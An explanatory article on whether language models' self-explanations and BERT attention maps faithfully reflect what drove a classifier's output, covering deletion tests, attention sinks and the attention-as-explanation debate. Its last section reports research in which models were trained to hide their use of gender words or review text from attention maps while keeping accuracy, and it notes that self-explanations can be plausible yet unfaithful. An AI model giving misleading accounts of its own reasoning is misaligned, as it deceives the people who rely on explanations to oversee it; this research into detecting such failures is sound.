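# Self-explanations from language models and attention maps of encoder models

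## What counts as explaining a model's answer

An explanation of a neural network's output is an account of what led the network to it. A network that processes language turns text into numbers, passes them through layers of arithmetic and returns a label, a score or more text. Nobody can find a reason for the output by following that arithmetic step by step. Two kinds of explanation are common. A language model writes text, so people can ask it why it gave an answer, and its reply is a self-explanation. An encoder takes in text but returns only numbers or labels, so researchers explain its output themselves, often with a picture of its internal numbers.

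Suppose that a chat model and a classifier built on BERT, an encoder that Google researchers published in 2018, both label the film review "The plot is thin but the acting is fantastic" as positive. When a user asks why, the chat model writes that the praise for the acting outweighs the criticism of the plot. Most people would give much the same reason, but their agreement is no evidence about how either network reached its label.

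### From a sentence to a label

Both networks are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, and all nine words of the review are common enough to be single tokens.

Each token starts with a fixed vector, a list of numbers that the network learned in training. The layers then change that vector according to the surrounding words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) shows this with the word "bank", which starts with the same vector in a sentence about a river and in one about a deposit. In the review, "thin" starts with the same vector as it would in "thin ice" or "thin soup".

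Each layer makes these changes by computing something from the running vector at each token position and adding the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector in a language model the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the starting vector and everything that earlier layers added. BERT's layers add in much the same way, but rescale the vector after each addition. The vector at a given layer and position is an activation.

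Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. A layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head compares vectors to compute attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and then combines information from the various positions in those proportions. For example, at the position of "thin", one head might give "plot" a weight of 0.6.

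In BERT, each position can use information from every other position, so the vector for "thin" can reflect the word "fantastic" five words later. In a language model, each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions. The vector for "thin" is therefore the same whether the review ends in "fantastic" or "dreadful", and only positions from the last word onward can reflect the whole sentence. The model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token and appending it.

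Devlin and colleagues trained BERT by picking 15% of the tokens at random, masking most of them and having the network recover the originals. To make a classifier, they put a special token in front of every text and use its final vector, C, as a summary of the whole text. In the base version of BERT, C holds 768 numbers. A classification head, one extra layer with weights W, turns C into a probability for each label by computing softmax(CWᵀ), where softmax converts scores into probabilities. The output for the review is two probabilities that add up to 1.

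Encoders are still heavily used to sort and search text. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) reports 90 million downloads of BERT-base in March 2025. The researchers also trained encoders and language models in pairs, on the same data and with the same recipe, so that only the direction of attention and the training task differed. The encoders did better at classification. On a standard inference test, an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a language model with a billion, even after the researchers had retrained the larger model as an encoder. On SST-2, a common sentiment test made of sentences from film reviews, BERT-base reached 93.1% accuracy and the best encoders in the comparison reached 97.1%.

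For a nine-word review, BERT-base processes 11 positions, including the special tokens at the beginning and end. Its 12 layers of 12 heads produce 144 tables of 11 by 11 attention weights, or 17,424 weights, and the activations after the 12 layers add another 101,376 numbers. None of these numbers is a reason for the model's answer, so somebody has to select among them or use an attribution method (an outside procedure that scores each input token's influence on the output), and then somebody has to interpret the result.

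The language model instead produces a finished sentence. It generates that sentence with the same next-token procedure as any other, and the answer "positive" is already part of the text it is continuing. The explanation may depend on the activations that produced the answer, or only on how people usually write about mixed reviews. Its wording doesn't show which, and it takes separate experiments to find out whether models can report their internal states at all, an ability researchers call introspection. At most, the chat model can explain its own label. If a user asks it why the BERT classifier chose "positive", its answer is a guess about another network.

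### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Earlier work often conflated the two.

Suppose that most of the training reviews that mentioned "acting" happened to be positive, and that the BERT classifier labels the review positive because of that one word. A heat map that colours "fantastic" is then plausible but unfaithful. One that colours only "acting" is faithful, though most readers would take it for a mistake because the word contains neither praise nor blame. If a second classifier did rely on "fantastic", the first heat map would be faithful to that classifier. Likewise, the chat model's sentence about praise outweighing criticism is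 faithful to the extent that it matches the model's computation, which the reader cannot see.

Classifiers do learn such patterns. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) describe BERT sentiment classifiers that largely ignore the text of a film review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10".

Measurements also show that one method can do better than another on one of the two qualities and worse on the other. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) tested attribution methods on longer film reviews in which people had marked the passages that supported the label. One method, LIME, perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. Its scores agreed with the human markings hardly better than random scores did (0.280 against 0.259, where 1 is perfect agreement). But removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered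 the classifier's confidence by 0.187, averaged over several amounts of deletion, compared with 0.058 for words removed in random order. Gradient scores, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token's vector, agreed better with the human markings (0.385), but removing the words they ranked highest lowered confidence less (0.142).

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on systems that translate activations into text and back, discusses an extreme case of faithfulness without plausibility. The first half of such a system could write text in a code that no person can read but that the second half can still turn back into the right activation.

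Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about the opposite failure, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. They consider a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the program's actual reasons. An unfaithful explanation that seems plausible may be the worst case there. Language models are well suited to producing such explanations because their developers optimize them for coherent and helpful replies. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call the models' self-explanations highly plausible and questionably faithful.

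### Deleting words and changing them

Reading an explanation does not reveal whether it is faithful, so researchers check it against the model's behaviour. The deletion test removes the words that the explanation names and runs the model again. For example, a heat map might highlight "fantastic" in "The plot is thin but the acting is fantastic", a review that a classifier labelled positive. If that word led to the label, deleting it should change the label or at least lower the probability of "positive". If the classifier relied on "acting" instead, it would still label the review positive, and the heat map would fail the test.

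DeYoung and colleagues turn the idea into two measures. Comprehensiveness is the probability of the original label on the full text minus its probability without the named words, and a high value counts in the explanation's favour. Sufficiency is the probability on the full text minus the probability on the named words alone. Here a low value is good, since the words should be enough by themselves. The following probabilities of "positive" are invented, for a classifier that reacts to both "acting" and "fantastic":

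| Words the explanation names | Full review | Without the words | Words alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fantastic" | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| "acting", "fantastic" | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.02 |

The longer explanation is more faithful when measured by comprehensiveness, but the shorter one is more faithful when measured by sufficiency. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals can occur between these two measures, and between each of them and a third, infidelity, which checks whether attribution scores correctly predict how much the output changes when the input changes. The choice of measure therefore partly determines which explanation counts as faithful. They think this choice should be justified by the setting in which people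 will use the explanation.

Researchers can run the deletion test on a chat model using only prompts. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) prompts a model to classify the sentiment of a review that calls a film about Ned Kelly awful. In a separate session, the model is told to black out the most important words, so that nobody could determine the sentiment from what remains. The classification prompt includes a note that words may be missing and allows the answer "unknown". If the model still answers "negative" when it classifies the blacked-out review in a new session, the words it removed were not necessary for that answer.

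The test has known weaknesses. Cutting words leaves broken sentences unlike those in the training data, so the probability may fall because the sentence is broken, not because the missing words mattered. Models can also stay highly confident about cut-down text that is nonsense to people, as Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Explainability for Large Language Models*. Removing words one at a time also treats them as independent, even though their effects can depend on other words. For example, "thin" is a criticism only when paired with "plot", and "but" matters because of the clauses it joins.

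Herrewijnen and colleagues think the test is unreliable for language models in particular. A language model may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word is removed, because it falls back on what it learned in training. They acknowledge that this can count against an explanation that named those words. Language models can also change their answer between runs or because of a missing comma, so one changed label is weak evidence.

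The counterfactual test changes the input but keeps it a complete sentence. If praise for the acting outweighed the weak plot, as the chat model's explanation says, the model should label "The plot is thin but the acting is wooden" negative. The explanation may also suggest that the model generally gives acting more weight than plot. If so, it should label "The plot is gripping but the acting is wooden" negative too, and a "positive" label would count against that reading of the explanation.

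*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) bases its definition of a faithful explanation on whether reading it helps people predict the model's answers to similar questions. An observer sees the model's answer to the original question, with and without the explanation, and predicts its answer to a similar question. Anybody can guess without an explanation that a review complaining of a thin plot and wooden acting will be labeled negative, so only an improvement on such guesses is evidence that the explanation is faithful.

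Predicting the model's answer is a different task from making good decisions with the model's help. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heat maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would find the first kind more convincing, so they would trust the model when it is right and do better at their work, even though the heat maps would show nothing about what the model relied on.

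### Why there is no answer key

A deletion or counterfactual test compares an explanation with the model's outputs. Ideally one would compare it with a description, in human terms, of what the network did, but no such description exists and people cannot write one. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone able to judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The words that people mark in a review show what would have influenced a person's judgment, so comparing an explanation with them measures its plausibility.

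Anyone can download BERT and retrace every multiplication behind the label "positive", but an explanation has to summarize those multiplications, and several incompatible summaries may fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computed XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 parts of the network that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each part could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. When they widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of such explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

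These are toy networks, and training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but think someone would have to show why the problem should disappear with size. Nobody can enumerate every such part in a model like BERT. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), this leaves indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary across tasks and models.

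Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the model's computation and loses information, so it will always be wrong for some input, and finding one such input adds little. They would rather know for which models, tasks and kinds of input an explanation is faithful enough to use.

Researchers can also test attribution methods by planting the reason for a model's answer themselves. Bastings and colleagues did this because four methods disagreed about the same BERT classifier. On a single film-review sentence, one method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, two gave it the lowest and the fourth gave it a middling score. The researchers inserted made-up symbols into real reviews, set the labels by the symbols alone and added these reviews to the original training data, making it 20% larger. BERT classifiers trained on the mixture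 scored at least 99.7% on test reviews where only the symbols determined the label, while classifiers trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. The classifiers trained on the mixture must therefore have relied on the symbols, so a faithful attribution method should rank them first. Some of the most popular versions of the methods did poorly even with simple planted patterns, while one that earlier work had dismissed as too simplistic did remarkably well on BERT. However, the test covers only the planted pattern, and a method that finds a made-up symbol may still miss what a classifier has learned from ordinary reviews.

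## What an attention map of an encoder shows and leaves out

People draw attention weights more often than any other numbers inside an encoder. Each weight belongs to a pair of tokens, so people can draw it as a cell in a grid or a line between two words. The hundreds of numbers in an activation have no such simple layout. In *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues suggested that attention could make models easier to interpret.

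### How one head computes its weights

An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors called the query, the key and the value. In BERT-base the full vector has 768 numbers and each of the shorter ones has 64. The head then computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all positions, and d is the length of a key. Each entry of QKᵀ is the score for a pair of positions, the dot product of one position's query with the other's key. Dividing by √d, which is 8 in BERT-base, keeps the scores from growing too large for training to work well. Softmax turns each row of scores into attention weights, and multiplying these by V gives each position a weighted sum of the value vectors.

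A shortened version of "The plot is thin but the acting is fantastic" shows how a head computes its output for "thin". It has only three positions: "plot", "thin" and the separator token that BERT places at the end of every text. We assume that their scaled scores are 2, 0 and 1. Softmax raises e to each score, which gives 7.39, 1 and 2.72, and divides each result by their sum to get weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The head's output for "thin" is 0.67 times the value vector of "plot", plus 0.09 times that of "thin", plus 0.24 times that of the separator. The layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads into one vector of 768 numbers, multiplies it by another matrix and adds the result to the running vector for "thin".

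An attention map shows only the attention weights. Each row belongs to a position that receives information, and each column to a position that supplies it. For a 20-token sentence, one map has 400 weights, and the 144 maps of BERT-base have 57,600. At BERT's maximum length of 512 tokens, the 144 maps have 37.7 million weights.

### What people saw in the maps

Most tools draw a map as a heat map or as two columns of words joined by lines, and Zhao and colleagues point out that both show the same numbers. Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, presented BertViz, which can show the lines for a few heads, thumbnails of every head (384 for BERT-large), or the individual query and key numbers behind a weight. One of Vig's examples uses GPT-2, a language model, and a text in which a doctor asks a nurse a question. In one head, "She" gives a high weight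 to "nurse", while "He" gives more weight to "doctor", which may be a sign of gender bias. Vig also warned that attention might be of limited use for explaining individual predictions, citing an experiment by Jain and Wallace that started a long dispute. A later tool, *AttentionViz* (2023), plots a head's queries and keys together to show trends across many inputs.

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) compared the attention maps of BERT-base with sentences whose grammar people had annotated. Each head's prediction for a word was the other word with the highest weight. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for always choosing the word at the best fixed distance. Another linked words such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% by the same method. BERT had not been trained on grammar labels.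 No single head did well across all grammatical relations, though. The best reached 34.5%, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word.

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, sorted attention maps by shape, labelling about 400 by hand and training an image classifier to label the rest. They found five recurring shapes: vertical stripes, diagonals formed by neighbouring words, stripes combined with diagonals, blocks within one sentence, and irregular maps. They thought the irregular maps were the most likely to capture interesting features of language. These made up between 32% and 61% of the maps, depending on the task, and the researchers treat those figures as an upper bound on the share of maps that capture such features.

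A head can match a feature of language closely and still matter little to the output. Kovaleva and colleagues found two heads that linked words by meaning, such as "agitated" to "he" in "He was becoming agitated". Disabling either head by making all its attention weights equal did not lower accuracy on any of their tasks. Disabling certain other heads raised accuracy, by up to 1.2 percentage points for a single head. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) found a correlation of only 0.015 between a head having an irregular map and repeatedly surviving when researchers pruned BERT.

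### A position stops standing for its own word

A heat map labels each row and column with a word. These labels are accurate in the first layer, where the vector at the position of "thin", for example, depends only on that word and its place in the text. From the second layer on, each vector also mixes in information from other words, so the labels are less accurate.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to measure the mixture in BERT-base. They calculated how strongly a small change in each input token would change the vector at a given position, and divided each token's effect by the total for all tokens. A position's own word had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other word had a larger share than the position's own word in 30% of cases. A linear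 transformation of the final vector could still pick out the right token from the sentence 93% of the time. The position labelled "thin" in layer 10 therefore still carries a trace of "thin", but a line drawn to it mostly represents attention to information from the rest of the review.

Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, tested how far this mixing separates the maps from the input words. They first compared each head's weights with the influence of the vectors that entered the head, and the correlation was above 0.85 for 90% of heads. When they compared the weights with the influence of the original tokens instead, the correlation was below 0.5 for most heads after four layers, and the median was below 0.25 in the last four layers. A map is thus a poor guide to which words a head combines, even though it describes well how the head combines the vectors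 it receives.

The mismatch can create misleading patterns in the maps. BERT's early layers give most weight to earlier positions and its deeper layers to later ones, as if it read from left to right. Pascual and colleagues found a much more even pattern when they traced the influence back to words, because later positions already contain information from earlier words by the time the deeper layers draw on them.

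### Different weights with the same result

Pascual and colleagues used only texts of up to 64 tokens, because in longer ones a head's weights may not be the only ones that produce its output. For example, suppose each value vector is a single number and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give a weighted sum of 2, and so do the weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The middle token looks least important in a map of the first set and dominant in a map of the second, but the rest of the network receives the same number.

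Brunner and colleagues proved that with more than 65 tokens, infinitely many sets of positive weights that add up to 1 generally give the same output, because BERT's value vectors have only 64 numbers. For shorter texts, such as a 20-token review, the weights are generally unique. They proposed subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and called the remainder effective attention. It can include negative numbers, so it no longer consists of shares. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) repeated the sorting of maps by shape with effective attention and found fewer vertical stripes and more blocks and diagonals.

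*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof ignores the constraint that a head's weights must come from its queries and keys. With this constraint included, whether the weights are unique depends heavily on the length of the key vectors. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) still treats the problem as real for fairly long inputs and proposes a correction that keeps the weights as proportions. In either case, the head did compute the weights shown in its map, and the proof only casts doubt on whether the output depended on those particular weights.

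### Weights multiply vectors of different lengths

Suppose a head gives the separator token a weight of 0.80 and "plot" a weight of 0.15. If the separator's vector has length 0.2 and the vector for "plot" has length 4, the separator contributes 0.80 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the sum and "plot" contributes 0.15 × 4 = 0.60. A heat map would show a dark cell for the separator and a pale one for "plot", although "plot" contributes almost four times as much.

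In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring this product instead of the weight alone. The vectors are the value vectors after the head's share of the final matrix multiplication. In BERT-base, their lengths typically varied by about 22% around a head's average, so the example above is extreme, but in one head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. For the separator token, weight and length had a correlation of −0.69, so high weights tended to fall on short vectors. The correlation for ordinary words was only −0.06.

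Rare words had longer vectors than common ones, with a correlation of 0.75 between length and frequency rank. The attention weights hardly correlated with frequency rank (0.06). So BERT reduces the influence of words such as "the" mainly by shortening their vectors, which a map of the weights cannot show.

A vector's length is also an imperfect measure of its importance. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out, and a long vector may change only numbers that don't affect the label.

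### The rest of the layer

The map leaves out the residual connection, which carries each position's running vector around the heads so that the layer can add their output to it. The diagonal of the map shows only how much a head draws on a position when computing the output at that same position, which is separate from what the residual connection carries.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, calculated how much of a position's new vector comes from other tokens. They began with the weights and added the missing steps one at a time, using Wikipedia text and BERT-base:

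| Steps included in the calculation | Average share from other tokens |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2% |
| Weights, vector lengths and residual connection | 22.3% |
| All of these and the rescaling that follows | 18.8% |

When the whole attention block is included, more than four fifths of the vector at a position comes from that position itself, although the attention weights alone make it look as if each layer replaces nearly everything there. Attention rollout, an earlier method of correcting maps, had assumed an even split.

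These figures seem to conflict with those of Brunner and colleagues, who found that a position's own word accounts for less than a third of the mixture after one layer. The two groups add up the tokens' contributions differently. Kobayashi and colleagues sum the contributions of all other tokens and then measure the length of the result, so contributions that point in different directions partly cancel. Brunner and colleagues measure each token's effect separately and then add the sizes, so many small effects count in full. Their measure also includes the feed-forward network, the part of the layer that comes after attention.

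The feed-forward network contains about two thirds of a layer's parameters. It processes each position separately, so it moves nothing between positions, but it can change the proportions of what is already mixed there. For example, if the vector for "thin" contains a lot of "but" and a little of "plot", the network might amplify the part that came from "plot". *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) compared maps from before and after this step and found that the proportions did change, most of all in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11 of BERT-base. The network often strengthened the links between pieces of one word or between the words of a fixed expression. The addition and rescaling that followed tended to undo some of the change.

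### Special tokens and attention sinks

Much of the weight in BERT's maps falls on tokens that are not words. Clark and colleagues found that over half of the weight in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator token. Their texts were mostly 128 tokens long with two separators, so an even spread would have given the separators about 1/64 of the weight. Kovaleva and colleagues traced the vertical stripes almost entirely to the separator and the classification token, a special token at the start of every text.

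A BERT classifier computes its label from the classification token, so that token's row in the last layer is the obvious one to draw when explaining the label. For film reviews and three of the six other tasks that Kovaleva and colleagues tested, the highest weight in this row was on the separator token.

Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to the separator when the pattern it tracks does not apply to the current word. The weights have to add up to 1, so a head that links objects to verbs must put its weight somewhere even when the current word is not an object. In that head, words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. From layer 5 on, small changes in the weight on separators also made little difference to BERT's output. The short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found fit this explanation well.

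Pascual and colleagues interpret the stripes differently. They found that the separator's vector contains information from the whole text and concluded that heads use it to collect general context. But their measure gives only each input word's share of the influence on a head's output and doesn't show how large that output is. The separator may well hold information from the whole text yet contribute very little of it.

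Researchers now call a token an attention sink if it attracts weight regardless of its meaning. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, compared sinks across several kinds of transformer. Language models such as Llama have a sink at the first token, which typically receives 30% to 40% of the weight. BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, another encoder, have sinks at both ends of the text, and the weight shifts from the beginning to the end as the layers get deeper. Ruscio and colleagues think sinks serve as fixed reference points for the other vectors, and they note that removing sinks makes models worse. That is compatible with the small effect Clark and colleagues measured, because a small change in the weight on a short vector does little, while removing the sink forces a large amount of weight onto other tokens.

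Researchers have not agreed on one explanation for all sinks. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports both the idle-head account and the reference-point account for BERT. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies the components that produce the sink in GPT-2, but each of them is missing from some other model that still has sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes additional, weaker sinks in 11 model families. These mostly arise in the middle layers and last for a varying number of layers. Hiding the first token in an attention map of such a model may therefore leave other sinks visible.

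### What two-way attention makes harder

Attention maps of language models have most of the same gaps. These models also have residual connections, feed-forward networks, attention sinks and value vectors of different lengths. Their vectors also become mixtures of information from several tokens, but each vector can draw only on its own token and earlier ones.

In a language model, the vector for "plot" in the example review can only contain information from "The plot", at every layer. If the last position gives "plot" a high weight, that weight cannot bring in information from "fantastic". In BERT, the vector for "plot" may already contain information from "fantastic" by layer 8. A high weight on "plot" could then bring the praise to the classification token, and in that case a reader of the heat map would wrongly conclude that the praise did not affect the label.

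An encoder also has far more possible routes than a language model, where a route is the sequence of positions that information occupies as it passes from layer to layer. With the 12 layers of BERT-base and the 11 tokens of the review, there are 11¹¹, or about 285 billion, routes between any input token and any final position. In a language model with the same number of layers and positions, information can only stay where it is or move to the right, which leaves at most 352,716 routes between two positions. This advantage is smallest at the last position of the prompt, because that position can receive information from every position before it. A smaller number of routes would be most useful there, since the model starts its answer from that position.

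### Maps of newer encoders

*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ModernBERT, a successor to BERT that accepts texts of up to 8,192 tokens. At that length, a single full map has 67 million weights. Only every third layer computes full maps. In the other layers, each position can draw only on a window of 128 tokens around it, so empty cells outside that window reflect the network's design, not the content of the text. ModernBERT also uses a faster method of computing attention that never stores the whole table of weights, so anyone who wants a map has to compute it separately. Ruscio and colleagues link the sinks at both ends of the text to the way BERT encodes word order. ModernBERT encodes word order differently, so its sinks may be elsewhere.

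Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, compared attention weights with causal effects in a model built on ModernBERT-large, which has 28 layers of 16 heads. The model chooses between options that each consist of a name and a description, and reads a score from a marker token in front of each option. When the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions in a sample of 320 questions, a fine-tuned version followed the name 66.9% of the time. Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 reduced this to 16.2%, while accuracy on questions with the original names barely changed (from 90.3% to 90.0%).

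The attention maps were a fair guide to the layers where this happened. The amount of attention correlated with the effect of blocking at 0.73 across layers, but at only 0.01 across individual heads. Picking the head with the darkest map would have been no more likely to find an important one than picking at random. No single head was responsible, and disabling the most influential one changed the result by only 8.8 points. The test covers one design and synthetic questions, so other encoders may behave differently.

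Khan and colleagues also examined versions they had trained with shuffled names. These versions usually followed the description, but blocking attention to the descriptions made them follow the name again 56% to 58% of the time. The markers had still been drawing on the names, but the descriptions had outweighed them.

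## Tests of attention as an explanation, and corrected maps

The dispute over attention as an explanation began with networks simpler than BERT. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly studied the BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text word by word in both directions and stores a vector for each word. A single attention layer on top gives each vector a weight, and the network computes its label from the weighted sum. BERT produces many attention maps, but this network produces only one row of weights, so a heat map of that row looks like a complete account of which words mattered.

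Jain and Wallace thought that if attention weights explain the label, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different output.

### Comparing, shuffling and replacing weights

Jain and Wallace trained networks on film reviews, tweets, news, hospital discharge summaries and several kinds of questions. They ranked the words of each test text by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they left the word out. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset), the weights had an average correlation of about 0.4 with the gradients and 0.3 with the effects of leaving words out. For newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, both figures were around 0.1. The gradients and the effects of leaving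 words out generally agreed much better with each other than with the weights.

A long text contains many unimportant words, and their more or less random ranking can lower τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leaving words out. Attention's correlation was also much higher in a network that processed each word separately before the attention layer (0.69 with the gradients on SST). In a BiLSTM, as in BERT, the vector at a word's position already contains information from other words.

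Next, they shuffled the weights 100 times per text, keeping the rest of the network fixed. For a negative film review in which the word "waste" had a high weight, the median change in the output was only 0.006. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the output by no more than 0.01. For the same review, they found a set that emphasized "was" instead of "waste" and gave essentially the same output. Such alternatives existed for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was the discharge summaries of patients with diabetes, where a few words reveal the diagnosis and moving weight off them changed the output considerably.

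Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, describe a later finding that helps explain why shuffling did so little. An LSTM's vectors for different words in a text are often very similar, so any weighted average of them gives nearly the same result.

### Erasing weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, also from 2019, Serrano and Smith used a less demanding test. They ignored the original words and tested only whether a weight reflects the importance of the vector it multiplies. They set the highest weight to zero, scaled up the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the label changed.

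In the main networks tested, the final attention layer weighted the sentences of a text, usually ten or fewer. Erasing the sentence with the highest weight changed the label in 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset, compared with 2% to 5% for a random sentence. A high weight therefore indicates some importance, but the label usually stayed the same without the top sentence, partly because texts are repetitive. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which may be enough to classify the question.

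Serrano and Smith also erased vectors one at a time, in ranked order, until the label changed. A good ranking puts the vectors that matter first, so it should need few erasures. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. In every network that mixed information between positions before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In networks without this mixing, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better, so the mixing seems to matter here too.

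### The reply and its four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A network computes its weights with parameters that it learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace had replaced these weights with numbers that no trained network had produced, and had chosen a new set for every text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also saw no reason why an explanation has to be the only one. They proposed four tests for BiLSTMs:

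- **Equal weights.** They fixed all weights at the same value and retrained the network. If it does as well as before, attention contributes little on that task and its weights are not worth explaining. This was the case for two news datasets, which they dropped.
- **Random starts.** They trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much the weights vary anyway. On SST they varied little. For patients without diabetes they varied a lot, so very different weights are less remarkable there.
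- **A simpler network.** They trained a network that sees each word without its context, and made it combine the words using the weights of the BiLSTM. If the weights are arbitrary, they should not help.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a second BiLSTM to give the same outputs as the original while keeping its weights as different as possible. Unlike the weights that Jain and Wallace found, these come from one set of parameters for all texts.

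The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. The last four columns are for the simpler network with weights from different sources.

| Dataset | BiLSTM | BiLSTM, equal weights | Simpler network, equal weights | Its own weights | BiLSTM's weights | Adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
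| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The adversary's results partly support Jain and Wallace. On IMDb it scored 0.905, about the same as the original network, although its attention weights were nearly as different from the original ones as possible. Two networks can therefore assign nearly all the same labels and produce very different heat maps. But the adversary's weights were much worse guides for the simpler network on three of the four datasets, so the original weights must contain some information about which words matter.

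However, that information may be more about the task than the network. Weights that favour words like "fantastic" would help almost any sentiment classifier, whether or not the BiLSTM relied on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves conclude that whether attention is an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that anyone looking for a single true explanation of a network's decision should be wary of attention.

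### Training attention to mislead

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, went further and trained networks to hide their use of particular words. They added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = −λ log(1 − a)

Here a is the total attention weight on the words to be hidden, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When these words receive 90% of the weight, the penalty is 2.3λ, and when they receive 1%, it is 0.01λ. Training therefore drives the weight down, but the penalty does not stop the network from using the words.

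One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data where gender was a strong clue. A BERT classifier reached 97.2% accuracy, compared with 95.0% when the researchers anonymized the gender words. Training with the penalty left accuracy at 97.2% but reduced the average weight from the classification token to the gender words from 13.9% to 0.01%.

Another task gives even clearer evidence that BERT kept using the hidden words. Pruthi and colleagues appended a random Wikipedia sentence to each film review and hid the entire review. When the review was removed, BERT could only guess (50.4% accuracy). With the penalty, it classified 90.9% of the texts correctly while giving the review less than 0.01% of the attention weight. They had also blocked attention between the review and the Wikipedia sentence in every layer, so the sentiment could not have reached the classification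 token through the Wikipedia sentence.

The simpler networks in the study got around the penalty in two ways. One network that did not mix information between words made the vectors of the hidden words longer, which offset their small attention weights. A BiLSTM moved the information to neighbouring positions. On a task where the label depended only on gender pronouns, the BiLSTM still classified over 99% of texts correctly after the researchers set the attention weights on those pronouns to zero.

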